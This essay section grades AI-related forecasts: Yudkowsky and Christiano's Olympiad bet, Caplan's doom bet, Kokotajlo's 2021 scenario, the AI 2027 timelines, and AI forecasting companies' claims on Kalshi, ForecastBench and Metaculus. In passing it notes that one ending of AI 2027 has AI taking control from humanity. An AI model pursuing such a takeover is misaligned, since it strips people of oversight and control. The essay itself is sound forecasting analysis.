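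Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 0.16 and Christiano had given it 0.08, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano stated both figures in advance in bits, saying that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold and that he himself would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

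A reader who began with even odds on which of the two was the better forecaster of AI could move to two to one, or 67%, in Yudkowsky's favor, though even that is probably too much. Christiano suggested such a shift but withdrew it because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. He also said that the question tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on their larger disagreements. They had looked for better questions but found none. The complete record of ten straight hits discussed earlier gave a likelihood ratio of 29, and Yudkowsky would need almost five wins like this one to match it.

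Yudkowsky and Christiano also both thought gold was unlikely. Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One commenter on Christiano's post said 30%, which scores 0.49 and beats Yudkowsky by more than he beat Christiano. Another described betting the market's price down from 58% to 40%, though a price that one person can move that far is weak evidence of what a crowd believed.

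The result mattered more for beliefs about AI than about the two forecasters. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%.

### A bet about the end of the world

Yudkowsky also has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks his fears about AI are fanciful. Under the terms given in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because nobody could settle the bet after the end of the world.

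In a debate, each side can keep describing the disagreement in its own way, but Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky required them to decide what would count as the end of the world. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, or if somebody deliberately destroys the world with an AI under their control. Other ambiguous cases go to a third party whom both accept. Introducing a later bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan calls his own summary of the disagreement "vague poetry" and then gives the literal wording.

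A bet can also show how strongly someone holds a belief, but this one is hard to interpret. Doubling $100 in thirteen years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan says he is mainly betting that real interest rates will stay below that. If Yudkowsky could earn 2%, his $100 would grow to about $129, and he would expect to profit from the bet only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%. But the stakes are small, and Yudkowsky had another motive. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and according to the terms, Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this talent to save the world.

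Caplan's perfect record also deserves some caution, since a bettor can decline any bet he expects to lose. Their bet can't add a win to Yudkowsky's record, because nobody would be alive to record it. If humanity survives until 2030, he will have a public loss, but not a very informative one. If he had put the chance of doom at 35% and Caplan had put it at almost zero, survival would favour Caplan by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad.

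## Daniel Kokotajlo: a scenario praised for its accuracy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks Yudkowsky deserves credit for being early, has written down far more of his own expectations. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay forecasting AI developments for each year from 2022 to 2026. This was fifteen months before ChatGPT was released, when few people other than researchers and hobbyists had talked to a language model. Admirers cite the essay's accuracy as a reason to take seriously *AI 2027*, a much more alarming scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025.

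### What the essay was meant to be

Kokotajlo set out to write a "detailed future history" as realistic as he could make it. He guessed what 2022 would be like, then based his guess about 2023 on that, and so on. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he never expected every detail to come true. If each of 35 statements in a story has a 90% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all 35 are right is only 2.5%.

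He thinks such stories complement ordinary forecasts with probabilities and deadlines. Writing out each step can show that a future he had dismissed is more plausible than he thought, or that the plot has holes he can't fix. It also led him to questions nobody had asked, such as what chatbots would say about their own feelings. But he didn't attach probabilities to the events in the story, so, as with Kurzweil's book, nobody can draw a calibration curve for it.

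### "He got it all right"

The best-known praise for the essay comes from Scott Alexander, who wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, "He got it all right." His next words were "Okay, not literally all", and he went on to list the misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the essay predicted. AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 instead of 2025. The wave of AI-generated propaganda it predicted hadn't appeared. Most of the essay's last two years were also still to come when Alexander wrote this in April 2025.

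Alexander added that someone who read the essay without checking its date could take it for a somewhat garbled history of the previous four years. He is an interested witness, since he co-wrote *AI 2027* and had been helping to publicize it, as he says in the same post. By then the essay had become a credential. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after it appeared. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the new scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it.

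### One grader and about an hour

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the fullest outside grading. It lists everything in the sections on 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction. The grader spent roughly an hour marking these predictions, mostly by intuition.

| Verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
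| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wholly wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The published version gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wholly wrong, but the figures for the three years add up to 9 and 7. A commenter noticed this and suggested a total of 37, but 35 is correct.

Kokotajlo got 54% of the predictions wholly right and another 26% partly right. The share he got wholly right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect of a story whose later years build on its earlier ones.

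The grader also scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and reported an average of 1.43. The table implies 1.34, so the grader may have changed some marks without updating every figure. The grader did revise several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so the grading was slightly less independent than it looks. Lifland didn't review all the marks carefully and doesn't endorse every score.

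The grader then scored each prediction's difficulty: 1 if people generally knew it already, 2 if it was the expert consensus, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to go by. Multiplying difficulty by correctness gives what the grader calls "smartness", which has a maximum of 10. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 for smartness. The research group Arb had earlier used the same scheme on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. The grader calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

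Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives the average difficulty of the predictions that came true, counting half-right ones at half weight. The grader doesn't calculate this figure. It is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo, between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend", and about 3 for Asimov. By this grader's marks, Kokotajlo was right very often, but his correct predictions typically weren't wild guesses.

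The smartness score also doesn't penalize failed predictions, however bold. A forecaster who gets two in five of the hardest predictions right ties with one whose predictions match the expert consensus and are always right.

As with Kurzweil, the number of predictions depends on who is counting. The grader first found 33, and a language model given the same job found two more. Some are hard to get wrong, such as the essay's remark that "the hype is building", which was counted as a prediction about 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

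### Where the essay went wrong

The grader thought the technical predictions had held up better than those about society. One of the worst predictions was that hype would fade in 2024 because most people who wanted chatbots would already be using them. Another was that the chip shortage would ease that year thanks to "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). The grader found seven fabs that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

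Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that he had overestimated how fast companies would build factories, but said his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to show how wrong he was. In the essay, he had written "lots" instead of giving a number.

Kokotajlo's largest miss was his prediction about propaganda. The essay describes partisan AIs and automated censorship dividing the internet until, by 2026, Western liberals and conservatives use entirely separate technology. He said he had basically missed this, and he declined to claim credit for the users who left Twitter for rival sites after Elon Musk bought it. Later in the interview, he said AI propaganda might be exactly as widespread as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or might be negligible. Nobody outside the companies and the bot farms has the data to tell which is true.

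He was right that capable agents would arrive in 2025, but wrong about how companies would create them. He expected companies to train language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He had also imagined assistants that played video games with their users, and he now thinks he could have worked out with some rough arithmetic that this costs a lot and earns little. He underestimated how many people would talk to chatbots. He had said hundreds of millions in 2026, and he told Collier that it was already billions.

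### How surprising the hits were

One of the three predictions the grader found most impressive was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. GPT-3, the best-known language model when Kokotajlo was writing, had used about 3 × 10²³ in 2020. Doubling that figure every year gives 5 × 10²⁴ for 2024, quadrupling it gives 8 × 10²⁵, and multiplying it by ten gives 3 × 10²⁷. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at work by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on how fast models were growing and extrapolated the trends. Anyone who chose a similar growth rate would have made a similar prediction, so he deserves credit specifically for choosing that rate.

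The grader first compared this prediction with a model that used 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a fourteenth of the predicted number. A commenter then pointed to Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10²⁵ and is a much closer match.

Another of the three was that by 2023 revenue would be "high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so". The essay put the cost of training the biggest models at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Collier notes that OpenAI was bringing in more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. The day after publication, Kokotajlo had added a note citing an estimate that the global chatbot market was worth about $2 billion and would grow by 30% a year. At that rate the market would reach $3.4 billion in 2023, large enough for the prediction to come true, but no large language model had yet paid for itself. If well-informed people in 2021 would have given the prediction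 one chance in four, a forecaster who was certain of it would have earned a likelihood ratio of 4 over them. However, the wording is loose, because it doesn't name a company and it concerns revenue, which leaves out the cost of running the models.

The best evidence of Kokotajlo's forecasting skill is probably his description of 2025. He wrote that making models bigger would no longer be "what's cool", and that developers would have them "run longer in bureaucracies of various designs before giving answers". By a bureaucracy he meant a set of AI models that call on each other and review each other's work, which people now call an agent framework. Companies did move in that direction, and in 2021 he had no trend to extrapolate that would have predicted it. He says he asked what the obvious next step would be once a model could write text, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.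 He recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that the essay seemed about right, so his advantage may have been larger over the public than over other insiders.

The third of the grader's favourite predictions was that there would be no substantially bigger models in 2024. Collier counts it as at least partly a miss, because companies did train some bigger ones.

The 35 predictions are also correlated to some extent, because many of them depend on language models continuing to improve as companies spend more on them. If the correlation between each pair of results were 0.3, the 35 would carry about as much information as three independent predictions (35 ÷ (1 + 34 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1).

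Nobody seems to have counted how many other people wrote a comparable scenario around 2021 and were wrong. Kokotajlo says that such scenarios are rare, which is in his favour, because fewer attempts make a lucky success less likely. If each author had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one would is 19% with four authors and 64% with twenty. Someone could search old blogs and forums to estimate how many there were.

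More recent scenarios are easier to find. Alexander mentions two that came before *AI 2027*, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known 2024 essay. The scorecard does not count AI revenue as a success, because the most generous estimate was about $60 billion a year and Aschenbrenner had sketched about $100 billion.

When Collier asked how much the 2021 essay should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the newer scenario extends fewer years into the future but includes more technological changes, among them an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself.

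### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI becomes better at coding than the best human engineers, and the company uses it to speed up its research. By around the end of the year, OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI takes control from humanity.

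In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of the pace the scenario predicted. Their headline estimate for progress was about 65%.

The scenario's accuracy varied a lot between quantities. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters in a separate 2025 survey were also too optimistic about this test. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

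The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that it first averaged within each category, such as computing power, and then across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

To see why, suppose the seven predictions about computing power were each at 95% and the other eight, in four categories, were each at 55%. The average of the 15 predictions is 74%, but the average of the five category averages is 63%.

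This choice affects when the dramatic part of the story would happen. The scenario reaches the start of 2027 about 21 months after April 2025, and the end of that year after about 33 months. Dividing both intervals by the pace and counting from April 2025 gives the new dates.

| Averaging method | Pace | Start of 2027 in the story | End of 2027 in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
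| By prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo give the dates in the first row themselves, then move them later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. They prefer to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and the method gave them the lower grade. But they chose it after seeing the results, so the record is curated in one respect, even though they published the alternatives.

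Time horizons present a similar choice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time. This horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace that the authors' 2025 model typically implied for an AI 2027-like future, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had publicised. A critic who goes by titotal had shown that the graph didn't represent the model well, and the authors promised $500 for finding this and other mistakes. The 0.66 figure is the right one for judging what the authors told the public, and 1.04 for judging their model.

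The most disputed figure is for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. A writer at Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and was at only 17% of what had been predicted. Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had since lowered their estimate of uplift in April 2025, and that it had grown about as fast as they expected, from a lower starting point. Similarly, if a child is predicted to grow from 100 to 110 centimetres, but was really 95 and is now 105, she has grown as much as predicted but is only halfway from 100 to 110. Lifland wrote that the figure meant progress was 17% slower than predicted, which would be 83% of the predicted pace, but he also called the number low, so this may have been a slip. Uplift is also the only quantity here that, as Lifland says, nobody can observe directly.

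Lifland and Kokotajlo graded most of the scenario's descriptive passages as on pace. They acknowledged that one passage, on how companies train chatbots, was already true when they published it, and that they had been wrong to give the leading company a three-to-nine-month lead. A reader asked which company they thought was leading now, because he saw no obvious leader.

The grade improved as more data came in. A note added to the post gives the pace as about 75% as of July 2026. By then Lifland had also said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and that their valuations were about on trend.

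*AI 2027* was unusual in predicting faster progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

Even a perfect grade for 2025 would be weak evidence about 2027. The writer at Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slower, more complicated change make similar predictions for the period before AI is very advanced. If so, a correct prediction for 2025 is about as likely under one view as the other (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Lifland objected that careful observers should see some evidence before then, and the writer softened the claim.

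### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance it would have arrived, were later. Many readers took the title to mean that they expected superhuman AI by 2027.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will arrive in 2026, 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028, 10% for 2029 and 45% for all later years combined. If no later year gets more than 20%, her mode is 2027, but she gives only a 30% chance that AI will arrive by the end of that year, and her median is 2029. Timeline forecasts often have this shape, because AI can't arrive earlier than now but could arrive decades later.

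When work on AI 2027 began in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027, but by publication it was 2028. Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast.

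AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published alongside the scenario, gave forecasters' separate median dates for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to after 2050. Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster on the project, gave a median of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040. Ranges this wide are honest, but a forecast that extends past 2050 is hard to prove wrong any time soon.

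In late 2025 the authors published longer timelines, and some news outlets compared the old mode with the new medians. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the authors had predicted fully autonomous coding "would likely occur by 2027". According to Longterm Wiki, the authors complained that *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The Independent* had exaggerated the change by making the same comparison. The authors could have prevented some of this with a different title, and they added a note on modes and medians to the scenario's front page only in November 2025.

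### Dates that moved both ways

The authors' medians really had moved later, though by less than the newspapers implied. In 2026 they moved earlier again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
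| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In their November forecasts, both men expected the second, harder milestone sooner than they had expected the first in their April forecasts.

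They gave reasons for each move. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because they now expected less help from AI before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of this delay because METR's time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and introduced new methods that use revenue and the speed-up of programmers.

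Revising a forecast in both directions isn't a fault, and it is more reassuring than always finding reasons to move the same way. Whether the dates moved too much is a separate question, and there are formal tests for it.

The forecasting company FutureSearch disagreed from the start. Its forecasters adapted the authors' models for *Timelines Forecast* and gave a median of 2033 for a superhuman coder after allowing for factors outside the models. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved towards FutureSearch's position. This did not show that FutureSearch had been right, because only opinions had changed. No superhuman coder had arrived, and no stated date for one had passed. In April 2026, as Kokotajlo and Lifland moved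 back towards earlier dates, FutureSearch brought its own date forward from 2032, the figure from one of its models, to 2031.

FutureSearch based this partly on parallels between the scenario and the news, while admitting that a story is hard to grade. Some parallels are close. In *AI 2027*, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic's researchers said much the same about its Mythos model. Others are looser. FutureSearch compares the scenario's leading company sidelining or firing employees who sympathise with AI safety in 2027 to the Pentagon declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. These are different events, though both involve politics and AI safety.

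### Ahead of schedule or far behind

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on the pace of research at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

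If METR is right, the scenario did well here, but its authors' more recent forecasts did badly. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. At 4%, that forecast would have a Brier score of 0.92 and a logarithmic score of 3.2. Lifland and colleagues reported the miss themselves and discussed possible reasons for it.

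The evidence is difficult to check. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and a figure near the bottom of that range would fit the model much better than one near the top. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it was proprietary. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

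In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the authors were moving in the right direction but could have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He also thought some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same month, using data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. Naam found that the tasks AI could handle were far shorter than *AI 2027* implied, and that OpenAI's real-world time horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than in the scenario. He used little data from Anthropic because it hadn't released enough. Both assessments could be accurate, because one measures the speed of research at one company and the other measures the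 work AI does at others. Whether *AI 2027* looks on schedule depends on which measure a reader uses.

### What the authors made it possible to check

Readers can argue about *AI 2027* in this much detail only because its authors published so much. The scenario has a date and specific numbers, and a public spreadsheet lists each quantitative prediction with its result. Their model is online for anyone to run, along with dated copies of their forecasts. They printed FutureSearch's later dates beside their own, and when they corrected one end of a range four days after publication, they marked the change. Unlike Kurzweil, whose readers had to find his mistakes themselves, they offered money to people who found errors.

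They could still have decided in advance how to average the results and used the same milestone in every forecast. They also regret not making predictions for more benchmarks, many of which didn't exist when they were writing.

The next check comes at the end of 2026, by which time the leading company in the scenario has revenue of $55 billion a year and a value of $2.5 trillion. The authors' model of a future on that schedule also implies that AI can by then complete coding tasks that would take a person about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that even with these results, it would probably be hard to be very confident about whether an AI takeoff would begin in 2027.

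## AI forecasting companies: reported profits and public tournaments

FutureSearch, the company that doubted the dates in *AI 2027*, also sells forecasts made by AI. Like its competitors Preseen and Mantic, it uses a program to guide language models such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long search for evidence before they state a probability. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Buyers who want evidence of accuracy will hear about trading profits and public tournaments, but outsiders can check only the tournament results.

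### Two founders' profits

In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported claims from the founders of two companies, Preseen and FutureSearch, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One founder told him that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The other said that his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one designed to profit whether share prices in general rise or fall.

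He grants that the stock-market result could be luck, but says he believes both founders. People who extrapolate trends in AI had long expected it to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks large profits would be a sign of that. He also thinks the best human forecasters probably beat the stock market, since somebody has to. A human may need several hours to find one mispriced bet on a prediction market and can put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrects, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. He also suspects that AI is especially well suited to finance. Preseen's bot had recently beaten every human in a finance tournament on Metaculus.

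These are good reasons to expect some AI traders to be making money, but they provide little evidence about these two companies' accounts. A founder whose bot had lost money would have been less likely to mention it.

Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies it by about 57,000, though the article later gives the multiple as 100,000. Hindustan Times gives the final sum as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. If Kalshi supplied that ranking, someone other than the founder has seen at least his total.

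Luck is a poor explanation for a gain of this size if the account is complete. A gambler who makes only fair bets with $35 can expect to end with $35, whatever system he uses, so his chance of reaching $2 million can't exceed 35 in 2 million, or 1 in 57,000. But if a million people each gambled $35 recklessly enough, about 17 of them could get there. To rule this out, and to check the rest of the claim, an auditor would need:

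- Statements from the exchange itself, showing every trade. Small gains on thousands of bets are much better evidence of skill than a few long shots that came in.
- A list of every account the company opened and every strategy it tried, including those it ran with pretend money.
- The date and size of each deposit and withdrawal. If the founder started with $35 and added $100,000 in the fifth month, the $2 million is not a return on $35.
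- Trading fees and the cost of running the AI.
- The risks he took, such as the largest share of the account that ever depended on one event.

Readers also need to know the period and benchmark behind FutureSearch's 25%. Over a single year, the best of ten accounts traded without skill could easily be that far ahead. If share prices fall by 20%, a market-neutral portfolio that earns only 5% beats the market by 25 percentage points.

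Alexander adds that FutureSearch had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket, another prediction market, by similar margins. In September, Hindustan Times reported that the company's Kalshi portfolio had grown 6% since June, from $100,000. That would compound to about 26% over a year, so the two reports may agree. But annualising three months of results has a milder form of the problem with Titan's annualising three weeks. When Alexander wrote, the portfolio's reported gains also covered a month at most, so the earlier claim probably rested on other trades.

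The usual way to check whether a streak was luck is to look at what happens next. Preseen's founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his feat because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. That is plausible, since repeating it would require winning more than $100 billion. He could still show a smaller profit on an audited account.

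Alexander's account is second-hand, and he is not wholly detached. FutureSearch let him try its system and write about it, and after he sent the company a draft, it added a feature he had wanted. He discloses all this and says that his instructions for signing up will "sort of be an advertisement".

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Epoch AI points out that the answers can't be in a model's training data because the questions are about events that haven't happened yet. Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line* that each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and armed conflicts. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, most entrants see the market's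 price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The p-value for the overall comparison was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

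The institute warned that the results were more consistent with parity between AI systems and superforecasters than with an AI lead. The superforecasters had forecast only once, in July 2024, so comparing them with 2026 systems depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to ask superforecasters for new forecasts in autumn 2026.

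Good Judgment, which competes with the AI companies by selling superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. This is a fair point about what its clients buy. But the AI systems also gave only one forecast on each market question, so the lack of updating didn't put the humans at an obvious disadvantage.

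Its more serious objection is that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so the model may have done little more than repeat them. MacKay's head of department had similarly done well by following the bookmakers' odds.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price they were shown, unchanged, would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's market questions. On this scale, 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The institute's own basic models scored lower than this copying strategy, with 51.5 when they weren't given the price and 68.1 when they were.

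Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was demonstrably better after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, at 5.7 and 4.7 points above the score for copying the price. The correction may be too harsh on those two, since other people had singled them out before Dominus ran his tests. Both may well know something the market doesn't, but on these questions most of a high score comes from the market price, which the superforecasters had also seen.

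### Why "indistinguishable" is not "equal"

"Statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster" means that a test didn't detect a difference, possibly because it had too few questions. Almost anybody would get this result on a ten-question test.

A series of Metaculus contests shows how misleading this can be. In each, a team of Metaculus' professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well. The figures come from Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus' analysis of the spring contest and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

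| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

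In late 2024, the interval for the difference between the bots and the professionals included zero, so the two groups were already statistically indistinguishable. But that result was too noisy to establish parity, and the bots lost heavily in the next two seasons.

The 2026 results are much better evidence that the gap has narrowed, because the scores themselves are close to zero. But Metaculus warns against treating the spring result, based on 99 questions, as a tie. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is compatible with a larger lead for either side.

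Whether the contest is between teams or individuals also matters. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, but in summer, according to Wilson, four did. Metaculus sells its professionals' services, so it has an interest in their reputation, but the published scores show the bots catching up.

### The Metaculus Cup and its many entrants

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. In the summer cup, which ended on 5 September, bots came first and second, humans came third and fourth, and FutureSearch's bot came fifth. Preseen didn't make the top five. No bot had won the cup before, and while it was under way Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning.

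The winner was Jeffrey Liang, a hobbyist in Texas, who beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He told the reporter that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. At the time, the bot was also leading a separate contest for AIs only, which makes pure luck less likely.

Fifty questions are still too few to rank good forecasters reliably. The cup also rewards forecasters for staying close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours a bot that can update its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, calls the bots' recent placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though the placings favour his side.

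The same result can also look different depending on who is counted. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the spring cup, which put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people. But it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

A company that enters several bots has more results to choose from. Preseen entered two in Metaculus's spring tournament for AIs, where Atlas finished second and Chestnut fifth out of 173. On the 99 questions that the professionals also answered, Atlas had the higher total. Chestnut skipped 28 of those questions but had the higher average, 23.2 points against 19.3, and beat the averages of six of the ten professionals. Midway through the summer cup, Chestnut was 40th. Preseen could accurately advertise either Atlas's spring rank or Chestnut's spring average.

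Multiple entries would also allow a trick that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes for single ones. When many of a contest's questions depend on who wins an election, a bot that treats one candidate's victory as certain will do extremely well if that candidate wins and terribly otherwise. This makes it more likely to come first than a bot that states honest probabilities. A company with two bots could back a different candidate with each, and one of them would be sure to do extremely well. Nothing suggests that Preseen did this. Metaculus lists every bot by name, so a reader can look up the ones a company doesn't mention, provided they carry the company's name.

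### How backtests mislead

Tournaments are slow because everyone has to wait for the events. Developers therefore rely on backtests, in which they have a system forecast past events and try to restrict it to information available beforehand. They can repeat a backtest as often as they like, which helps them improve a bot but also lets them keep adjusting its instructions until the instructions happen to suit those particular questions.

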